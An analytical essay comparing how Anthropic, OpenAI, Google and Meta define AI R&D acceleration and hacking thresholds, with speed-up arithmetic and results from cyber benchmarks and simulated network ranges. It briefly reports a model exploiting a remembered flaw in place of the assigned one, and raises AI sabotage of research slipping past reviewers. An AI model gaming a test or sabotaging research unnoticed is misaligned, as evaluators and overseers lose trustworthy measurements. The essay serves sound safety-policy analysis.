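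Google expects acceleration to come from models integrated with the company's workflows, not from a model alone. This makes it hard to say which model reached the level, since a modest model in an excellent research system might accelerate research more than a better model that staff use as a chatbot. Google also gives this as a reason for recommending less security at this level than at the automation level, because a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit.

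Google can judge its models' ability to do AI research by its own rate of progress as well as by test scores, because it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does to use its models for that purpose. It lacks this advantage for hacking, where an attacker may put much more effort into drawing out a model's ability than the developer did in testing. The developer therefore has to allow for performance it hasn't seen.

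Meta has no separate threshold for AI research. Its framework lists the skill as one thing that could lead to loss of control, in a scenario where new capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. The example given is the ability to autonomously and consistently complete tasks that represent the work of an AI researcher. Unusually, the scenario depends on how fast the company evaluates its models, so a company with slow evaluations would meet it at a lower speed of progress than one with fast evaluations. That seems right, since the danger here is that nobody has had time to check the models.

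### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold repeatedly. In October 2024, the threshold applied to systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, by fully automating entry-level AI research work, and the higher level by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

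The February 2026 rewrite dropped the entry-level standard. For the remaining threshold, Anthropic offered a more concrete measure: AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that overall AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant overall capabilities.

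On its website, Anthropic called this a minor update that didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it said the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Which of the two tests applies matters because a developer could pass the productivity test well before the capability test.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, changed the baseline. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such contributions.

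To see why both rates matter, suppose that AI capability rose by at most 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. Chips then become scarce, and progress would fall to 5 points a year without AI, but with AI's help it stays at 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Under version 3.4, the company wouldn't cross the threshold until progress reached 20 points a year.

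Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same rate. This is a fair reason to leave the case out of a test of acceleration. But AI would be responsible for half of all progress in this example, so staff would depend heavily on research they might not be able to check. Anthropic's misalignment threshold could cover part of that danger.

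A second condition is that the doubling plausibly comes in large part from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic also counts acceleration that it either observes or expects, whereas Google's wording is "has been used" and OpenAI's requires several months of sustained speed. Zinner points out that including forecasts is useful because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmarks show it. Anthropic relied on its wording in November 2026, when it based its announcement on future models and its overall rate of progress. Under this wording, a company can meet the threshold before any single one of its models does.

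Under the policy, Anthropic would also consider the threshold met, regardless of speed, if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning up to five times what the staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would meet the threshold.

In the July changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding protections might be sensible. The entry-level standard of 2025 was roughly this kind of threshold.

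### Twofold and fivefold speed

Both companies' speed tests compare the time needed for the same amount of progress. At twice the baseline speed, a year of progress takes six months, and at five times the speed it takes about ten weeks.

This is different from doubling the yearly gain in an ordinary sense, because AI developers usually measure progress in multiples. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. The two together give a ninefold effective increase. At double speed, the developer gets two years' worth in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81 and not 18. In general:

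yearly increase at k times the speed = (baseline yearly increase)^k

AI would have to do much more to reach the fivefold test, based on the same numbers. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year, so all the extra progress must come from better algorithms. For double speed, algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. For fivefold speed, the total is 9^5 = 59,049, so algorithms would have to become 59,049 ÷ 3 = 19,683 times as efficient in a year, which is nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

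The calculation is only an illustration. OpenAI measures generations of models rather than effective computing power, and the split between chips and algorithms could be quite different. If algorithms had contributed more than half of past progress, algorithmic progress wouldn't need to speed up as much.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI always compares with 2024. If ordinary progress had already become 50% faster than in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, a further speed-up of about 3.3 times would bring the total to five times the 2024 rate. OpenAI requires the model to be the cause of the improvement, which might exclude some of the unrelated gain, but it doesn't explain how to separate out the model's contribution. Anthropic's wording addresses this problem more directly.

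### Objections to OpenAI's fivefold test

Critics argue that OpenAI's speed test would come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would spend six months progressing at five times its 2024 pace before the model met the condition. That equals two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace, or six new generations of models at four weeks each, not counting any progress OpenAI made while speeding up.

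The delay is worse if progress keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues' growth equation can be run with the average estimates given earlier and a first doubling in 4.5 months. Software progress then reaches twice its starting speed after about nine and a half months and five times after about fifteen, and it grows without limit less than four months later. Real progress would hit some bottleneck first, and the inputs are very uncertain. Still, if anything like this happened, a developer that waited for several months of fivefold speed would wait through the most dangerous period.

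OpenAI's other indicator should prevent such a wait, since a superhuman research agent would meet the threshold immediately. But a superhuman scientist is already better than people at AI research, so this indicator may also give little warning. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "superhuman" means better than its average scientist, its best one, or a whole team.

The speed test also lacks detail. OpenAI doesn't say how to decide whether two improvements are equivalent. If a new model improved much more than o3 did at mathematics but much less at running experiments, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a full generation ahead. OpenAI doesn't define "several months" either.

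One proposed replacement is a fixed limit based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. OpenAI would halt development once an independent body judged that a model could complete half of all tasks that take people two months. A good researcher might take roughly that long to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The limit would give outsiders a number to check, though its supporters concede that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Testers would need many two-month tasks, along with evidence of how long skilled people take to do them. The horizon also measures ability on tasks, not the effect on a company's research.

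The best reply to the charge that the Critical threshold comes too late is that High is meant to serve as an earlier warning, and preparation begins long before Critical. OpenAI says that High marks the point where self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it expects to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

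A large factor also has an advantage, because estimates of research speed are imprecise and a developer can dispute a twofold increase more easily than a fivefold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just below the required doubling. Disagreements over such small differences would matter much less if the threshold were a fivefold increase.

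These replies answer only part of the criticism. The High threshold can make up for a late Critical threshold only if it leads to enough preparation. For self-improvement, the framework's specific requirement at High is tighter security. A large factor doesn't help much if nobody can say what counts as a generation. The complaint about vague wording therefore seems correct, but whether the complaint about timing is correct depends on how seriously OpenAI treats High.

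OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, is a chance to fix the wording. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company acted because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. On 18 November, it described new procedures for handling its models, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and reviews before a model moves to the next stage, but these don't define what counts as a generation or a superhuman scientist.

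### Comparisons with the best humans

Hardly any of these thresholds are defined as the point where AI matches the best human hackers or researchers, though they are commonly described that way.

For hacking, only Meta explicitly compares AI with people. Its zero-day scenario involves flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more, on average, to find. Meta also gives the example of a system that maps complex networks significantly faster than a professional offensive security expert. Both comparisons are with experts in general, and the second covers only one part of an attack.

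OpenAI and Google define their thresholds by targets and consequences instead. A model with mediocre skill might reach OpenAI's High level because it can run thousands of operations at once, which no human expert can do. A model that outperformed every human at finding flaws in one kind of software might still not be Critical, because it couldn't exploit many different systems.

The AI research definitions come closer. The most obvious case is OpenAI's superhuman scientist, which is most naturally read as better than the best human. OpenAI's High level is much lower, since an assistant equivalent to a mid-career engineer is well short of the best.

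Google's automation level probably comes closest to requiring parity with top researchers. The model must be able to do the work of "any" of Google's teams that improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any" could mean every team, including the strongest, or at least one team, in which case a model could qualify by automating the team with the most routine work. The first reading better fits the phrase and the very high security that Google recommends at this level.

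Anthropic's substitution test requires models to replace its entire research staff, including its best researchers. This is harder than beating those researchers at most tasks, because models that did 95% of the work brilliantly wouldn't be a full substitute if people still had to choose the research direction. Anthropic could meet the speed test with models that were worse than its best scientists at every task but cheap enough to do far more work, because that test doesn't compare models with individual people.

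Of the four policies, Anthropic's has the clearest reference to the best humans, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold applies to a model that lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says there might be hundreds of these specialists, describes the team's money and training, and uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. No company has defined the best hackers or the best AI researchers in comparable detail.

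## Whether matching the best humans marks the point of danger

The argument that the danger starts when AI matches the best human hackers or researchers is reasonable but incomplete. The danger also depends on how cheaply and quickly a weaker model can work and, for AI research, on how much computing power is available.

### The case for human parity

Organisations plan their defences around attackers they know about. A bank can study decades of break-ins to estimate what an ordinary criminal could do, or what an elite state team could do with a year to prepare. It also relies on the elite teams being few and mostly busy elsewhere. As long as a model is worse at hacking than those teams, its attacks will probably resemble something defenders have already seen. A model better than all of them might find kinds of flaw that nobody knows to look for, and past attacks would then be a poor guide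 to the damage it could do.

AI research depends on human ability in a similar way. A supervisor can check a researcher's work because the supervisor, or some colleague, could have done it. Safety teams and regulators also expect new models to arrive about as fast as talented people can develop them. Neither assumption is safe once models outperform the best researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good made a version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

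Parity also has a practical advantage, since testers can give people and models the same tasks and compare the results.

Defences depend both on the skill of the best attacker and on skilled attackers being scarce, slow and expensive. A mediocre model could change that scarcity, speed or expense, and past experience would then stop being a good guide well before AI matches the best humans.

### What parity leaves open

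Suppose five experts each solve a different half of a set of hacking tasks, and together they solve nearly all of them. A model that solves 60% does better than each expert but much worse than the team. Whether it matches the best humans depends on whether the tester compares it with individual experts or with the whole team.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at METR, summarises recent developer tests of AI research skill. Models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but the models rarely solved complex debugging problems, and a working researcher has to do both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that scores on capability benchmarks may not reflect how much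 work AI automates in practice.

A claim that AI matches the best humans also needs to specify a budget. Some models solve a hard problem only if the tester pays for a huge amount of computation, which makes them poor substitutes for a person. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count AI research as automatable only when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost.

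Even a cost limit can give the wrong result. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, at first defined one level of AI as beating top experts at half their price. He later noticed that if such AI existed, wages would fall and the price of computing power would rise until employers hardly cared which they hired. A model could therefore fail the cost test because it was so capable. He now allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the experts.

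Experts also use AI, which changes what they can do. If a researcher hands most of the work to a new model, a test against that researcher largely compares the model with itself. Greenblatt avoids this by comparing the model with top experts who have only the AI systems available by January 2023.

### Many cheap attempts

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if someone runs it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

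chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An expert who succeeds half the time is 25 times as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but an attacker who can run the model 100 times has about the same chance of success as the expert has in three attempts (1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%).

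But the attempts often won't be independent. Copies of one model share blind spots, so if the first copy misses a flaw, the others will probably miss it too. Suppose the 2% is an average, and the model succeeds in 20% of attempts against one target in ten and never succeeds against the other nine. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target then have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand more would barely raise it.

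But an attacker who doesn't care which target falls can try 100 different targets once each, which brings the chance of at least one success back up to about 87%. Shared blind spots therefore protect a particular hospital much better than they protect hospitals in general.

Earlier attempts may also change the odds of later ones. A defender who notices the first few can block the rest, and an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed next time. Speed generally favours the attacker, because a defender has little time to respond if all 100 attempts happen within an hour.

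Repeated attempts are also much less useful when it is hard to tell a success from a failure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that on software tasks that are easy to check, an AI can keep working, notice its mistakes and recover from them. Attackers often know right away whether they have got in. If a model gives a researcher 100 ideas and two are good, the researcher still has to find those two, and checking each idea may require an expensive experiment. Large numbers of weak attempts should therefore be more useful in hacking than in research.

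### Help for people who are already skilled

A model could also be dangerous as an assistant. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 policy, objects that OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on "automating" either operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. AI might hugely increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. A test that compares the model alone with an expert alone would miss the danger from the two working together.

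AI Lab Watch is nevertheless fairly relaxed about misuse of models that run only on the developer's servers. It expects small-scale misuse to come first, which would alert people and let the company withdraw the model. The state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 partly fits this pattern, because the company noticed it, but only after the attacks had begun. The argument is weaker for a fast campaign, and it fails for stolen or openly available weights, which no company can withdraw.

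Greenblatt thinks models slightly better than an entry-level researcher could seriously accelerate progress in AI research, because they would be fast, cheap, and better than any person at a few narrow tasks.

In an autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reports that much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If the estimate is roughly right, AI helped double the pace of improvement without matching Anthropic's best researchers.

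### Why parity might not speed up research much

Research would not necessarily take off as soon as AI matched the best researchers. Testing an idea usually requires training models, and a brilliant researcher waits as long for a training run as anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Anthropic also adds the condition "given enough compute" when it describes a future system that designs its own successor.

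A formula known in computing as Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the work that AI accelerates, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Take a research project that used to last ten days, and suppose AI makes some of the work ten times faster (s = 10):

- If AI accelerates 90% of the work (p = 0.9), nine days shrink to 0.9 and one day stays the same. The project takes 1.9 days, which is about 5.3 times faster.
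- If AI accelerates half of the work (p = 0.5), five days shrink to half a day and five stay the same. The project takes 5.5 days, which is only about 1.8 times faster.

If AI can do only half the work of AI research, even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed of research. How much of the work AI can do therefore soon matters more than how good a researcher it is.

Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. Staff using its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the roughly twofold increase in the pace of progress. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 if AI makes about 52% of the work 12 times faster. But people may also overestimate their productivity, so waiting for experiments may not explain the whole gap.

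### Whether labour can replace computing power

One objection is that p isn't fixed. Researchers with plenty of time can replace some computation with skilled work by designing smaller experiments, writing more efficient code and discarding bad ideas before testing them. Suppose AI researchers in the second example also halve the computation that each experiment needs. The waiting time falls from five days to two and a half, the whole project takes three days, and the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 3.3.

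Nobody knows how far labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from changes in their relative prices. If companies shift heavily toward whichever becomes cheaper, one can probably replace the other. Both economists also helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive.

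There is also evidence that small experiments can miss important improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that training methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many of the best ideas work only in large models, even very clever researchers can't find them with small tests.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding is still evidence against a hard limit in the very near future, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen at five or ten times the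 current speed, when many more AI researchers would compete for the same chips.

### Feedback loops

The speed-up formula leaves out the feedback that occurs when faster research leads to a better model, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could make acceleration self-sustaining, so that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

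They conclude that full automation wouldn't guarantee this, contrary to Good's argument. New ideas may become harder to find faster than models become better at finding them, or a shortage of computing power or data may weaken the feedback. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms to growth in the effort spent improving them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives a value of 1. The last term is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimates this term at about 6.5.

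The product exceeds 1 if the middle term is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if every extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has properly measured how much engineers' productivity rises with each point, but the paper gives a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The paper therefore concludes that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it was probably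 getting stronger.

This is consistent with Chan, Winter and colleagues' growth equation, which gave accelerating progress on average estimates. That equation assumes that AI already does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make 9% too high. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the 15% requirement.

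However, the paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using this instead of the threefold figure raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. Because the conclusion is so sensitive to this one input, the calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for reassurance.

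Anthropic's autumn data are also inconclusive. Staff reported about twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model as they had from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that increase would meet the 15% requirement only if the newer model scored at most about five points higher than Mythos 5.

Acceleration might also start and then fade. If two parts of the training process each use half of the computation and AI improves only one, eliminating all of that part's computation would only double efficiency. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with clear scores, such as optimising code, while remaining poor at choosing research directions. Revenue from better models could ease some of these limits by paying for more chips and data, but this takes longer than changing software. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American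 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of the technical bottlenecks was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The feedback model leaves it uncertain whether the acceleration will compound.

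### Greenblatt's levels as an alternative scale

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes describing AI systems by how much useful research labour they add. A "3x AI" helps an AI company as much as having all its employees run three times faster. The comparison is with the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. The company gets a reasonable time to adapt, such as six months, and can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries.

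| Level | Greenblatt's description | His guess at overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | Generally feels as smart as a fairly junior engineer, but has much more knowledge and speed | About 1.6 times faster |
| 10x AI | Generally feels as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company | About 3.2 times faster |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work that people can do remotely, and at least twice as fast | Very unclear; he has seen rough calculations of about 15 times |
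| Very generally superhuman AI | Far better than people at virtually all cognitive work | None |

The overall gain is smaller than the gain in labour partly because Greenblatt assumes that software accounts for only two-fifths of AI progress. Most of the rest comes from more computing power, which he leaves unchanged. He also assumes that compute bottlenecks remove a quarter of the gain from 3x labour, which gives:

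2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6

With no bottleneck, the result would be 1.8, and if bottlenecks removed half of the gain, it would be 1.4. For 10x AIs, the same assumptions give 4.6 and 2.8. Greenblatt's central guess is 3.2, a loss of about 39% of the gain, because he expects computing power to become a larger obstacle as labour speeds up.

On this scale, AI greatly accelerates progress well before it matches the best researchers. Overall progress more than triples when AI is roughly as smart as a median engineer. If bottlenecks take away a quarter of the gain, the doubling in Anthropic's policy corresponds to about a 4x AI. Greenblatt later wished he had added a level for full automation of AI research, which he thinks probably comes before AI beats top experts at everything. For example, a model might automate the research while still being worse than people at vision.

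The scale avoids some of the problems with parity. It takes speed and low cost into account, and it separates a model's usefulness from the supply of chips, so two companies with the same model but different data centres can agree on its level. It is less informative about misuse, since an AI that helps a well-funded company may be much less useful to a thief without the computing power to run it.

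It is also hard to define. One reader pointed out that companies already use AI to generate training data and judge answers for newer models. If reasoning models would have been impossible without this, an old and fairly weak model might already count as a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do. The reader then objected that this definition could miss a model that is poor at ordinary staff work but so good at producing training tasks that it sets off rapid progress. One suggested fix is to count a model as reaching the level if it doubles ordinary labour or if overall progress is more than 1.5 times faster.

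It is also uncertain how much progress a given amount of labour produces. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### Different answers for hacking and AI research

For hacking, the right threshold depends on the target. Waiting until AI matches the best humans would be too late for ordinary organisations, because an attacker can run a weaker model cheaply against many victims or use it to help skilled people. The expected cost of one successful break-in would be a better measure, since it reflects both the success rate and the price of each attempt.

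Parity with the best humans is a more useful sign of danger for the few well-defended systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Repeated attempts help attackers less against these systems, because copies of a model tend to fail for the same reasons and watchful defenders can respond. The best comparison is with an elite team that has months to prepare, rather than a single expert in a timed test. A model somewhat below that standard could still be dangerous if it gave hundreds of groups an ability that only a few states now have. OpenAI's two hacking levels roughly follow this division. High mainly concerns the scale of attacks, and Critical concerns hardened targets.

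For AI research, whether models match the best human researchers is a poor guide to how much they speed up progress. Progress can speed up a lot before models reach that level, and may speed up only modestly afterwards if experiments remain slow. Clymer and colleagues similarly say that agents needn't become able to dramatically accelerate the development of catastrophic capabilities at the same point that research is automated. A threshold based on the pace of progress measures acceleration more directly, but the developer also needs an earlier warning sign.

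Human ability matters more for oversight. If nobody at a company can judge whether an AI's research is sound, the company could miss sabotage or a serious mistake no matter how fast the AI works. Oversight depends on how well the staff who review the work can judge it in the time they have. They may be much less skilled than the company's best researchers, so this danger could also begin before AI matches the best humans.

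## Measuring AI hacking ability

Tests of hacking ability range from puzzles that take a model minutes to attempts to hack widely used software that last for days. Testers can easily run hundreds of puzzles, which gives fairly precise scores, but the puzzles are quite unlike a real attack. The most realistic tests produce only a handful of results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence together to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

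### Isolated challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to recover a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts its challenges by the expertise they require. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

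Digital Today reports that at the end of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was more than four points above its 68.6% score, so a gap of three points between two models probably means little.

These challenges test one skill at a time and give the model an exact goal. Some have published solutions that may be in the model's training data. Developers also give their models different tools, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

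SRE-Bench, one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), uses privately written software to avoid published solutions. The model must work out what 262 compiled files do without seeing their source code, and it gets credit for a file only if it meets all six objectives. Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If Sol's attempts had been independent and every file equally hard, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.559)^4 of the files in four attempts, or about 96%. It actually solved 68.7%, so it must have kept failing on many of the same files.

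### The trend in task length

The share of challenges that models solve is hard to compare over several years, because testers keep replacing the easy ones. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon for hacking, which is how long human experts need for challenges that a model solves 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

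In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of eight months gives a 2.8-fold increase over a year, while 4.7 months gives a 5.9-fold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

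The estimated doubling time rests on a small number of models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. A more serious problem is that the test has too few hard challenges for the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The test is therefore saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show which of the strongest models is better.

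AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per challenge, compared with up to 100 million in its simulated networks. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, but it also means that the published horizons understate what an attacker could achieve by paying for more computation.

OpenAI has dealt with saturation by retiring its internal capture-the-flag set and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, both of which it had used to judge whether models were at the High level.

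### Exploits for known flaws

Some benchmarks give the model a known, real flaw and require it to build a working exploit. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no working example. British and American government testers used ExploitBench to assess the model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

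An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. A complete exploit in any attempt earns full marks for that flaw. Otherwise, the score is the share of the 16 signs that appeared in at least one attempt. A model that showed eight signs on every flaw would score 50% without completing an exploit.

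The table gives results from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran the two ExploitBench sets and ExploitGym without production safeguards, or with access that ordinary customers don't have.

| Test | Material | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 flaws | Running code, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recent high-severity V8 flaws | Running code | 5.5% | 39.0% |
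| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Running code by means of the assigned flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 known flaws in two browser engines | Finding and triggering the flaw | 79.1% | 85.4% |

Astra got its perfect ExploitBench score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model had seen the test material, or something close to it, during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

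A model that remembers published flaws can still help an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fixes. But a score that depends on memory is a poor guide to how the model would do against flaws nobody has written about, which matter most for OpenAI's Critical threshold.

OpenAI therefore built the second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, far below its original 100%, and contamination probably explains some of the difference. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of running code, whereas the original score includes partial credit and combines five attempts. The newer flaws may also be harder, and with only 20 of them, each is worth five percentage points.

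During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. I find this more informative than the score because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers the flaw, but its scoring is stricter. There is no partial credit, and the model passes only if a second AI agent confirms that the exploit used the assigned flaw. A model that substituted a flaw it remembered, as Astra did on ExploitBench, would score zero. OpenAI used an updated version that stays offline throughout each run, partly to make cheating harder.

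Grading errors can also cap scores below a model's true ability. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro couldn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an agent to check the cause.

OpenAI gives no human scores for these benchmarks, so Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym might be far above or far below what a good exploit developer would manage in a month. The V8 tests also cover only part of a browser, and a real attacker would usually have to get past further protections.

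### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by completing a long series of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a company's network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI records how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes, so even a failed run shows how far the model got.

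In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one had never completed it. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

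Both ranges are small, and the model starts with access to the network. No defenders respond, and the tests don't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

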